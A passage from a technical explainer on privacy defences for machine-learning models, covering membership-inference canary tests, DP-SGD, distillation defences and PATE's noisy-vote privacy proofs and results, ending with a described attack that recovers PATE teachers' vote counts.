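| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
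| DP-SGD, epsilon about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, epsilon about 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

All rates are at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Data-free distillation looked like the safest of the five defences on ordinary members, but it exposed more of its canaries than any of the others except RelaxLoss.

### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

Aerni and colleagues tuned their first DP-SGD model by the same rule, maximising privacy while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher. They used newer techniques that improve DP-SGD's accuracy, such as training on several altered versions of each picture and averaging the model's weights over time. The model's epsilon of 3,600 is too high to guarantee protection against any realistic attack, yet LiRA found only 2.7% of the canaries. HAMP, the best of the five other defences, exposed about ten times as many. The DP-SGD model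 with 91.1% accuracy also protected its canaries better than all five, although SELENA and data-free distillation were one to two points more accurate.

No theory yet explains why DP-SGD does so well with so little noise. Attacks often fall far short of what a privacy guarantee allows. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested several versions of LiRA on models with an epsilon of 8, and none came close to the theoretical maximum. But a small gain in accuracy can come with a large loss of protection. Aerni and colleagues raised accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% by halving the noise and increasing passes through the data from 16 to 25. The share of canaries found then rose from 9.5% to 63.2%, which is worse than SELENA at a lower accuracy.

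An owner who uses DP-SGD in this way therefore has to test the finished model, as with any defence that has no proof. A stronger attack could also change the ranking. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) gives similar reason for caution, describing research in which some membership attacks succeeded against DP-SGD with weak noise or limited clipping.

High accuracy may require leaving some records exposed. Aerni and colleagues cite Feldman's proof that, when a dataset contains many rare cases, the most accurate classifiers have to memorise some of their labels. The last one or two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 may depend on this memorisation.

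### What the results mean for DMP

The five defences did not include DMP with separate reference data, so the results apply to it only by analogy. The closest comparison is data-free distillation, whose student also never trains on the private records. That defence's high canary rate shows that keeping private records away from the student is not enough to protect the most exposed ones.

DMP may still leak less, since its reference inputs come from the same population as the private data and are selected partly for how confidently the teacher answers them. But Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation barely protected some records even with reference data from the same population. Only a canary test of DMP itself could show how it compares with well-tuned DP-SGD.

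### Later tests

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, repeated the test on three picture collections, again with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models. Two of them had worked on the original study. They did not test distillation, but their results for RelaxLoss and DP-SGD followed the same pattern. LiRA found the following shares of canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

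| Dataset | No defence | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 13.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 91.3% | 78.5% | 4.4% |

The best evidence against this pattern comes from Li and colleagues, whose defence MIST has no proof either. They selected the 1,000 pictures that LiRA could identify most easily in undefended models, then attacked those pictures in defended ones. They combined MIST with Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures. At a false positive rate of 1%, the strongest attack found these shares of the exposed members:

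| Dataset | No defence | HAMP | DP-SGD | MIST with Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 16.2% | 29.0% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 41.5% | 18.8% | 16.1% |

MIST did better than DP-SGD on both datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-100. But the models correctly classified only about 70% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 30% of CIFAR-100 ones, far below the accuracy in the canary tests. Li and colleagues also appear to have used the original version of DP-SGD. They chose the exposed pictures using undefended models, so a test adapted to MIST might reveal other weak points, as the paired canaries did for SELENA.

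Li and colleagues also tried removing the 1,000 exposed pictures before training, but this did not make the remaining members safer, probably because other pictures became the new outliers. On CIFAR-100, attacks found 26.5% of the remaining members, compared with 25.7% of all members before the removal.

### The case for defences without proofs

Accuracy is the strongest argument for these defences. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists recent DP-SGD results of 81% to 83% on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8 without public data, while SELENA reached 93%. The gap is much smaller if the owner can first train on public images, as methods that did so reached 92.7% at an epsilon of 2. An owner with public reference data for DMP may be able to use it for this pretraining instead. These accuracies may not carry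 over to other tasks, because only 7 of the 11 techniques that Bao and Bindschaedler tested delivered all of their claimed improvements in new settings.

Distillation can also require less computation than DP-SGD. A pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times longer with DP-SGD than with ordinary training, according to Bao and Bindschaedler. In Li and colleagues' timings, DMP with generated reference data took about twice as long as ordinary training, and SELENA took 17 times as long. But DP-SGD may need fewer passes. Aerni and colleagues used 16 passes for their 91.1% model and 200 for the undefended one, and report that DP-SGD needed about as much computation overall as the least computationally demanding defences they tested.

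Real attackers may also be weaker than the ones in these tests. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found that combining ordinary precautions against overfitting with initial training on public images reduced LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-100 from 15.8% to 2.4% and raised model accuracy from 69% to 84%. Those rates cover all records, so we can't tell from them what happened to the most exposed ones.

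*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* goes further, arguing that such attacks rarely justify a defence that reduces accuracy. It counts an attack as a serious threat only if, among other conditions, at least 95% of its accusations are correct when one candidate in ten is a member. It also argues that an attacker can be certain of a person's sensitive details only if the training data covers the whole population, in which case everyone is already known to be a member. But it accepts that membership can be sensitive, for example in data from an addiction treatment programme.

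The most exposed records can meet the 95% standard even when typical ones do not. If one candidate in ten is a member, SELENA's rates in the canary study imply that 88% of accusations would be correct for ordinary pictures and 98% for the canaries. A real attacker would probably do somewhat worse, because setting such a strict threshold from shadow models is unreliable.

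## How do noisy votes from many teachers give a proof of privacy?

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) divides the private data among many teachers, so each record can influence only one teacher's vote. The data owner adds enough random noise to the vote counts to hide a single vote, and the student learns only from the noisy results. PATE has a proof of differential privacy, unlike SELENA and the other unproved defences that exposed canaries.

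### The procedure

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced PATE in *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It runs as follows:

1. Split the private records into parts that do not overlap, and train one teacher on each part, with no protection.
2. Take a public input $x$ and ask every teacher for its top class. Let $n_j(x)$ be the number of teachers that vote for class $j$.
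3. Add independent random noise to every count and release only the class with the highest noisy count:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \left\{ n_j(x) + \text{Lap}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) \right\}$$

4. Repeat this for a fixed number of public inputs, and train the student on the resulting labels. Release the student and keep the teachers secret.

$\text{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is Laplace noise, whose probability density is proportional to $e^{-\gamma|z|}$. Its average size is $1/\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means more noise. Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and $\gamma = 0.05$, so the noise changes each count by 20 votes on average. If 240 of the 250 teachers vote for pneumonia, this noise almost never changes the winner.

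The student receives hard labels, unlike a DMP student. Papernot and colleagues also tried averaging the teachers' full probabilities, but the student's accuracy improved too little to justify the extra privacy loss.

### From one vote to a guarantee

Suppose the owner removes Alice's record. Only one teacher trained on it, so at most one vote changes. If it does, one class's count falls by one and another's rises by one.

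Shifting a count by one changes the density of any noisy value by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma}$, because $|z|$ changes by at most one. Two counts can shift, so the probability of any set of noisy counts changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\gamma}$. The winning label depends only on the noisy counts, and its probability therefore obeys the same limit:

$$\Pr[f(x) = j \mid D] \le e^{2\gamma}\,\Pr[f(x) = j \mid D'],$$

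where $D$ includes Alice's record and $D'$ does not. This is the definition of differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2\gamma$ and $\delta = 0$.

The proof holds however the teachers learn, even if Alice's record changes her teacher completely. It also covers everything the owner does with the labels afterwards, since processing a differentially private result without going back to the private data cannot weaken the guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker has the student's weights and can query it without limit.

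The total epsilon grows with the number of labels. At $\gamma = 0.05$, each label has an epsilon of 0.1. (Papernot and colleagues give 0.05 in their description of the experiments, but their theorem implies 0.1.) By simple addition, 100 labels have an epsilon of 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000.

Simple addition assumes that every label reveals as much as it possibly could about the same person. This is very unlikely over many labels, and allowing a small $\delta$ takes advantage of that. For $T$ labels, a standard formula gives

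$$\varepsilon = 4T\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)},$$

or 5.8 for 100 labels at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Papernot and colleagues reported 2.04 for the same number of labels, by taking into account how strongly the teachers agreed.

### Why agreement lowers the cost

If pneumonia is almost certain to win with or without Alice's record, the answer "pneumonia" reveals almost nothing about her. The chance $q$ that noise makes some class other than the leader $j^*$ win is at most

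$$q \le \sum_{j \ne j^*} \frac{2 + \gamma(n_{j^*} - n_j)}{4\,e^{\gamma(n_{j^*} - n_j)}},$$

which shrinks quickly as the lead grows.

To turn this into an epsilon, Papernot and colleagues used the moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues had developed for DP-SGD. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how much likelier an answer is with Alice's record than without it. For several whole numbers $\lambda$, the accountant calculates a limit on $\alpha(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda c}]$ for each label. There are two such limits, and it uses whichever is smaller:

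$$\alpha(\lambda) \le 2\gamma^2\lambda(\lambda+1), \qquad \alpha(\lambda) \le \log\!\left[(1-q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e^{2\gamma}q}\right)^{\lambda} + q\,e^{2\gamma\lambda}\right]$$

The first limit does not depend on the votes. The second, which holds when $q$ is below about one half, approaches zero as $q$ does. Adding the limits for all the labels gives a total $A(\lambda)$, and epsilon is the smallest value of $(A(\lambda) + \ln(1/\delta))/\lambda$.

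The following example uses invented votes from 250 teachers, with $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

| Votes for pneumonia, bronchitis and broken rib | Limit on the chance that another class wins | Epsilon for 100 such labels |
|---|---|---|
| 240, 8, 2 | 0.005% | 1.44 |
| 120, 90, 40 | 22% | 5.3 |

The clear images add so little to epsilon that the 1.44 comes almost entirely from the choice of $\delta$. Papernot and colleagues tried $\lambda$ only up to 8, so their epsilon could not fall below $\ln(100{,}000)/8$, or 1.44. They reported exactly this figure for 500 labels on a dataset of diabetic patients.

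An epsilon calculated in this way depends on the private votes, so publishing it could reveal something about them. Papernot and colleagues describe how to add noise to the epsilon before publishing it, but they did not add it to the figures they reported. They say the noise would have a scale below 0.5 for one of their image datasets and below 1.0 for the other.

### Gaussian noise and a threshold

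Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) improved PATE in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. Disputed inputs cost the most privacy, and the teachers' answers to them are also the most likely to be wrong. The 2018 version therefore refuses to label most of them:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the highest vote count. If the result is below a threshold $T$, give the student no label.
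2. Otherwise, add fresh Gaussian noise with a smaller standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to every count, and release the winner.

The first step needs noise because a refusal also depends on the private data. The setup for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used 250 teachers with $T = 200$, $\sigma_1 = 150$ and $\sigma_2 = 40$. This much noise makes the check crude, so it accepts 63% of inputs on which all the teachers agree and 31% of those on which the leading class has only half the votes.

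But the check also adds little privacy loss. The privacy loss from Gaussian noise is proportional to the squared change in the counts divided by the noise variance. The check uses only the highest count, which one record can change by one. When the owner releases a label, one record can change two counts by one each. With the noise used in each step, the worst-case privacy loss from a check is about 1/28 of that from a label.

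Gaussian noise also has thinner tails than Laplace noise, so very large values are rarer. If the leader is ahead of a rival by four times the noise scale, the rival wins 2.7% of the time with Laplace noise and 0.23% with Gaussian noise. At eight times the scale, the chance falls to 0.08% with Laplace noise and less than one in 100 million with Gaussian noise. These chances add up over all the rival classes, so the difference matters more for tasks with many classes.

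Papernot and colleagues also tested an interactive version with two rounds. In the second round, the teachers mostly label inputs on which they disagree with the student, so the owner doesn't use up the privacy budget on labels that the student can already predict.

### Results of the two versions

| Dataset | Version | Labels | Epsilon | Delta | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
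| MNIST | Original | 100 | 2.04 | $10^{-5}$ | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Original | 1,000 | 8.03 | $10^{-5}$ | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | $10^{-5}$ | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | Original | 500 | 5.04 | $10^{-6}$ | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | Original | 1,000 | 8.19 | $10^{-6}$ | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | $10^{-6}$ | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Income | Original | 500 | 2.66 | $10^{-5}$ | 83.0% | 85.0% |
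| Income | 2018 | 524 | 1.90 | $10^{-5}$ | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Diabetic patients | Original | 500 | 1.44 | $10^{-5}$ | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Glyph | Original | 4,000 | 4.3 | $10^{-8}$ | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | $10^{-8}$ | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | 2018, interactive | 4,341 | 0.84 | $10^{-8}$ | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The house numbers are photographs from Google Street View, and the income data comes from a census. Glyph has 65 million private images of printed characters in 150 classes, and its students learned from 5,000 teachers. Papernot and colleagues give the interactive student's number of labels as 4,341 in one place and 10,422 in another.

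The original PATE result on MNIST improved on the DP-SGD result of the time, 97% accuracy at an epsilon of 8. The 2018 version gave the student more labels at a lower epsilon on the first three datasets in the table. But most of these tasks are easy. For CIFAR-10, Bao and Bindschaedler list one teacher-student method, with 70.8% accuracy at an epsilon of 2.92. They also list a method without teachers or public data that reached a similar 69.3% at an epsilon of 3.

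### The best shape of noise

Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, tested whether other kinds of noise work better. They used a family of distributions with density proportional to $e^{-|z|^r/\sigma}$, which gives Laplace noise at $r = 1$ and Gaussian noise at $r = 2$. A higher $r$ gives thinner tails but requires a larger $\sigma$ for the same privacy guarantee.

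One experiment used 10,000 sets of votes from the original PATE teachers for each of MNIST and the house numbers to compare 20 values of $r$ from 1 to 4 at equal privacy. Values from 1 to 2.5 gave about equally accurate labels, and higher values did slightly worse. In DP-SGD, Gaussian noise did at least as well as every other shape tested between $r = 1$ and $r = 2$.

This finding seems to conflict with the 2018 result that Gaussian noise gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Laplace noise. This may be because the 2018 comparison used Glyph, with 150 classes instead of 10, and because Rinberg and colleagues calculated epsilon without regard to how strongly the teachers agreed. Gaussian noise helps most when agreement is strong.

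### What the proof costs

Each teacher learns from only a small part of the data, so the 250 MNIST teachers were right only 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 99.2% for one model trained on everything. Their noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. The student reached 98.0% because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled digits, using a generative adversarial network to find the structure in them. Papernot and colleagues warn that this may work less well for data such as medical records, where the classes are less visible in the inputs.

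Adding teachers allows more noise in the vote, but only if each teacher still has enough data to train on. The Glyph teachers had 13,000 images each, whereas an owner with 10,000 hospital records could give each of 250 teachers only 40. This shortage of data per teacher is why PATE did so badly against DMP in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's comparison on 25,000 images.

The limited number of labels also reduces accuracy. On the house numbers, doubling the labels from 500 to 1,000 raised the original student's accuracy by eight points, but also raised epsilon from 5.04 to 8.19. The owner can get more from each label by choosing the inputs more carefully. Papernot and colleagues tested this with students that did not learn from unlabelled data. When the teachers labelled the inputs about which the student was least certain, its accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points for the same number of labels.

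The vote can give the wrong answer for rare groups. Suppose 100 patients in the private data have a rare disease, and the owner assigns them at random to 250 teachers. About 167 teachers will have no example of the disease and will probably vote for a more common one. Even if the other 83 or so all recognised the disease, they would be outnumbered two to one. The privacy guarantee requires that one record have little influence on the result, and this also limits the influence of a small group.

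Glyph shows some of this effect. Some of its classes are at least five times as common as others, and at least 10% of its images are mislabelled. Papernot and colleagues suggest that these problems explain why the student remained about seven points less accurate than a model without privacy. Even a model trained on 200,000 labels reached only 77% accuracy. The threshold may make matters worse for rare groups, because teachers tend to disagree on unusual inputs.

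Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, confirmed that PATE can create differences in accuracy between groups and between individuals. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) derives a limit on this unfairness. The limit grows with how far the student's weights move and how sensitive the most affected group's loss is to such changes. The owner can adjust the amount of noise, the number of teachers and the strength of the student's regularisation.

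Choosing the number of teachers involves a compromise. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) reports that larger ensembles give more robust predictions. But they also leave each teacher with fewer examples of a rare group.

### Voting on artificial inputs

PATE also needs public inputs from roughly the same population as the private data. Several variants generate synthetic inputs instead. *TabPATE* (2026) does this for tables of records. Its teachers share a pretrained model, which classifies a record by comparing it with labelled examples in its input. Each teacher's examples come from a different part of the private data.

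The simplest version of TabPATE draws artificial records at random from the possible range of each column. This step doesn't involve the private data, so it uses none of the epsilon. The owner can also use part of the epsilon to make the records more realistic, which leaves less for labelling them. The noisy votes then provide the labels, and the owner releases the labelled records as examples for the same pretrained model.

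Other variants use the votes to train a generator. *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026) repeats the following steps until it has used up the chosen epsilon:

1. Train each teacher to distinguish its own part of the private data from the generator's artificial records.
2. Have the teachers vote on whether each record in a new artificial batch is real, and add Gaussian noise to the count.
3. Train a student on the noisy answers, and train the generator to produce records that the student takes for real.

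The generator learns only through the student, so it has the same guarantee. The owner can then produce any number of artificial records without weakening that guarantee. G-PATE, an earlier method, combines the teachers' gradients with noise and passes them directly to the generator, without a student.

These systems are complicated, and bugs in the code can invalidate the proof. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites research by Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, who found that such bugs made many of these systems leak more than their stated guarantees allowed.

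### One teacher with noisy training or noisy answers

An owner with too little data to split among many teachers can train a single teacher with DP-SGD. Any student of that teacher has the same guarantee, however many soft labels it receives, provided that the reference data contains no private records. But the noise makes the teacher, and therefore the student, less accurate.

Another option is to train the teacher normally and add noise to what it passes to the student. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation*, combined this with data-free distillation:

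1. A generator turns random numbers into artificial images, and the teacher and student both classify them.
2. For each image, the method computes the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's answer. It keeps only the largest entries and rescales them to a fixed length $\beta$. This limits how much any private record can change the result.
3. It adds Gaussian noise and uses the noisy gradient to adjust the student's own answer, which becomes the training label.
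4. The student trains on these labels. The generator then learns from the student and not from the teacher, so that it also receives only noisy information.

Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies at $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, epsilon 10 | Student, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 91.0% | 90.1% | 84.0% |
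| CelebA (faces), hair colour | 88.7% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| CelebA (faces), gender | 93.5% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

On chest X-rays, the student was right 81.7% of the time at an epsilon of 10 and 74.1% at an epsilon of 1. In the same study, classifiers trained on images from PATE-GAN and G-PATE, two PATE-style generators, reached only 41.7% and 58.1% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 0.1, Liu and colleagues' student fell to 29.2% accuracy.

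These epsilons may be far too low. The formula for the noisy labels multiplies the noise by $\beta$, which was at most 0.005 in these experiments, but the privacy proof omits this factor. If the experiments followed the formula, the noise was at least 200 times smaller than in the proof, and the proof's calculation would give an epsilon above 100 on MNIST. Liu and colleagues also report 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2. This result needs independent confirmation because it is a large improvement over the DP-SGD results that Bao and Bindschaedler list without public data, even at an epsilon of 8.

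A second version replaces some of the teacher's labels with random ones. With ten classes and an epsilon of 1, it would keep the teacher's label only 23% of the time. Choosing only among the student's three most likely classes would raise this to 58% when the teacher's label is one of them. The student reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST at a stated epsilon of 1. However, the proof compares two sets of artificial images that differ in a single label, and one private record could change the teacher's labels on many images, so the stated epsilon does not limit what the student reveals about a patient.

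### Certifying how much a record can change a model

PATE's proof assumes that one record could change a teacher completely, which is usually far too pessimistic. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) instead calculate how much the records can change a model. During training, their method tracks a range for every weight, wide enough to include the result of training on any dataset that differs from the real one in up to $k$ records. These ranges give a range for each prediction.

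The noise cannot depend only on the real dataset, because its size would then reveal something about the data. The method therefore also considers datasets further away, but gives them less weight:

$$S = \max_k\, e^{-\beta k}\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is an upper bound on how far one more changed record could move the prediction when up to $k$ records already differ, and $\beta$ is now a discount rate that depends on epsilon. The owner adds noise proportional to $S$.

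Ghitu and Wicker report that this method beat PATE by "several orders of magnitude" on a simple linear regression and on California house prices. Both tasks involve predicting a number, for which PATE is poorly suited because its teachers vote for classes, so the result does not show that the method would beat PATE at classification. Each noisy prediction also still weakens the privacy guarantee, as each PATE label does.

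The advantage also depends on how tight the ranges are. For a guarantee with $\delta = 0$, the method uses noise that often takes extreme values. By Ghitu and Wicker's formula, the method has a smaller error than Laplace noise at 90% confidence only if $S$ is below about 6% of the largest change possible for any dataset. At 99% confidence, $S$ must be below 1.2%. The condition is much easier to meet if the owner accepts a small $\delta$.

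The same approach can protect a model's weights directly, without a student. At low epsilons, it did significantly better than DP-SGD on MNIST and on film reviews when both used the same batch size, learning rate and other settings. DP-SGD often needs different settings to do its best, so tuning each method separately would give stronger evidence. Large networks are also a problem when the owner adds noise only once, at the end of training, because the discount rate then has to shrink in proportion to the number of weights. For a network with a million weights and an epsilon of 1, even a dataset that differs in 60,000 records receives a discount of only 1%, so the noise has to be almost as large as it would be without one.

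## What do the guarantees cover, and what do they leave out?

Differential privacy limits how well anyone can tell from a student whether a particular record was in the private data. It does not protect the reference data, it may cover only one of a person's many records, and it does not hide what the data shows about groups of people. Distillation without noise has a much weaker guarantee, that the student reveals no more than its teacher.

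### No worse than the teacher

By the data processing inequality, no attack on a student can have a higher true positive rate than the best attack on its teacher at the same false positive rate, as long as the private records affect the student only through the teacher. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove this in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* for any two datasets that differ in one record.

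The inequality is of little use when the teacher leaks fully. If the teacher is one of the undefended models that exposed every canary in the tests by Aerni and colleagues, the inequality allows attacks on the student to reach a true positive rate of up to 100%.

The guarantee also depends on how the owner selects the reference inputs. It holds under DMP's entropy rule if the rule picks from an independent pool, because the rule uses only the teacher's answers. It fails if the owner removes near-copies of private records from a known public collection, because the missing items can reveal members. The inequality does not apply if the student trains on the private records themselves, as in SELENA, or on images from a generator trained on them.

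### Processing cannot weaken differential privacy

Differential privacy sets an absolute limit instead of a comparison with the teacher, and the limit survives any later processing. To see why, take a differentially private teacher, and fix the reference data and the random choices in the student's training. Each possible teacher then leads to exactly one student. Let $S$ be the students that would make an attacker answer "member", and let $T$ be the teachers that lead to them. For datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record,

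$$\Pr[\text{student} \in S \mid D] = \Pr[\text{teacher} \in T \mid D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{teacher} \in T \mid D'] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{student} \in S \mid D'] + \delta.$$

Averaging over the random choices does not change the inequality. The same argument works for PATE, with the set of noisy labels in place of the teacher. The owner can then filter the labels, distil the student again or publish the student's weights without increasing epsilon, as long as they don't go back to the private data.

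### What epsilon means for an attacker

Kairouz and colleagues show that differential privacy is equivalent to two limits on an attacker's error rates, which must hold for every attack and every pair of neighbouring datasets:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad 1 - \text{TPR} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - \delta - \text{FPR})$$

The first limit matters most for confident accusations. *That which we call private* (2019) uses it to cap an attacker's advantage at $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ when delta is negligible. Using both limits lowers the cap to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. At an epsilon of 1, the two caps are 63% and 46%.

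The next table ignores delta. The last column gives the highest probability of Alice being a member that an attacker could justify from the released model, after starting with an estimate of 1%.

| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members | Highest justified belief about Alice |
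|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2.04 | 0.77% | 7.7% | 88.5% | 7.2% |
| 4.3 | 7.4% | 73.7% | 98.7% | 42.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The original PATE student for handwritten digits had an epsilon of 2.04, so its guarantee is strong. At an epsilon of 8, the first limit constrains only attacks with a false positive rate below 0.034%, or about one false accusation per 3,000 non-members. The 99.97% in the table comes from the second limit. The more accurate of the two original PATE students for house numbers had an epsilon of 8.19, so its proof rules out almost no realistic attack.

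Real attacks may succeed much less often than these limits allow, partly because differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) studies an attacker who knows only that the training data is a random half of a known pool. This attacker can be right about a record at most two-thirds of the time, even for some procedures with no finite epsilon. For example, suppose a hospital publishes only whether its number of diabetic patients is odd or even. Someone who knows about all the other patients can work out whether Alice is diabetic, but anyone else learns almost nothing. This difference in what attackers know may partly explain why DP-SGD resisted attacks so well at epsilons far too large to guarantee anything.

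Attack results also limit what a proof can guarantee. *Setting $\varepsilon$ is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes privacy auditing, in which researchers attack a procedure and calculate the smallest epsilon consistent with the results. In Aerni and colleagues' canary test, LiRA found 72.2% of canaries under data-free distillation at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring sampling error and a small delta, no valid proof could give that procedure an epsilon below $\ln 722$, or about 6.6. For their most private DP-SGD model, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 3.3, while the proof gives an upper bound of about 3,600. The true value could be anywhere between the two, because an attack can show that a procedure leaks but not that it is safe.

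### One pair of numbers can hide a lot

A single epsilon and delta can understate the protection a guarantee provides. Suppose the released result is a number with Gaussian noise, and Alice's record shifts it by at most one standard deviation of the noise. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true positive rate above 1.8%. The same procedure has an epsilon of about 4.4 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, but the limit derived from those two numbers alone is 8%.

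*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) instead describes a guarantee by the highest true positive rate at each false positive rate. A single number, the size of the shift in standard deviations, determines the whole curve. But a single number does not suit every procedure. PATE uses noisy voting, for which finding an exact formula for the curve remains an open problem in general. An owner who adds Gaussian noise can use the curve for releasing all the noisy counts, since the winner depends only on those counts. That curve is valid but may be too pessimistic.

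Even a small delta can allow a complete privacy failure. Consider a procedure that publishes each person's full record with a probability of $10^{-5}$ and otherwise releases nothing. It satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of $10^{-5}$. With 10,000 patients, however, it has about a 10% chance of publishing at least one record. PATE and DP-SGD do not work like this, but epsilon and delta alone do not rule out such a procedure.

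### Records and people

PATE's proof covers the records that trained the teachers. It does not cover the reference inputs, which the student trains on directly, so Papernot and colleagues require those inputs to be public or non-sensitive. Jagielski and colleagues warn owners not to treat distillation as protection for the student's own training data, some of which their attacks identified. If the reference data is private, the owner can also train the student with differential privacy. Jagielski and colleagues cite a method by Mireshghallah and colleagues that trains both the teacher and the student this way.

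The proof also compares datasets that differ in one training example, but one person may contribute several. According to *User-Level Differential Privacy* (2023), many private learning algorithms implicitly assume that each user contributes only one. If Alice has ten hospital visits on record and the owner spreads them over ten PATE teachers, her records can change up to ten votes instead of one. A label with an epsilon of 0.1 for one visit then has an epsilon of up to 1 for all ten visits together.

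PATE can protect a person who contributes several records without adding extra noise. Rinberg and colleagues describe a version that gives all of a user's data to a single teacher, so that the person can still change only one vote. DP-SGD in its usual form limits the influence of each record separately, so the epsilon for a person with ten records could be ten times as high as for a person with one.

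Even an owner who groups records by person may miss some information about Alice. A message can describe several people, and *How to DP-fy ML* notes that it is hard to choose a unit of protection for text. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, warn that correlated data can weaken the protection. Her brother's genetic record, for example, reveals something about Alice even if the owner has removed hers. Researchers have proposed variants of differential privacy for such cases.

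### Steps that the reported epsilon may not count

Each setting an owner tries on the private data adds to the privacy loss. If each training run has an epsilon of 1 and the owner compares ten runs before releasing the best, simple addition gives a total of 10. The total is higher if the comparison also uses private records. Papernot and colleagues chose the number of PATE teachers by measuring the accuracy of teachers trained on the private data, but their reported epsilon covers only the labels given to the student.

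PATE's reported epsilon of 2.04 also depends on the private votes, so publishing it without noise could reveal something about them. A limit that ignores the votes is safe to publish. For the same 100 labels, the standard formula gives a limit of 5.8, which Kairouz and colleagues' exact theorem for repeated use of private data lowers to about 4.3.

The teachers must also remain secret. A stolen PATE teacher could reveal details of its training data however small the student's epsilon is, and outsiders who could query a DMP teacher could attack it directly. If outsiders could query PATE's noisy vote, epsilon would grow with each answer, and the owner would eventually have to stop answering or add so much noise that the answers became useless.

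NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates these dependencies with a pyramid that has epsilon at the top, security in the middle and data collection at the bottom. Each layer can protect privacy only as well as the layers below it allow. The defences also assume that the training code is trustworthy. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* describes altered code with which an attacker could identify over 99% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while ordinary privacy tests showed nothing unusual.

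### Recovering the teachers' votes

PATE releases only the winning class, but the noise can reveal the vote counts to someone who asks the same question many times. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, developed an attack that works as follows:

1. Send the same input to the teachers repeatedly and record how often each class wins.
2. Calculate how often each class would win for any proposed set of vote counts. With Gaussian noise, the probability that class $k$ wins is

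$$\Pr[k \text{ wins}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi_k(\alpha) \prod_{i \ne k} \Phi_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the probability density of class $k$'s noisy count and $\Phi_i(\alpha)$ is the chance that class $i$'s noisy count is below $\alpha$.

3. Adjust the proposed counts until the calculated frequencies match the recorded ones.
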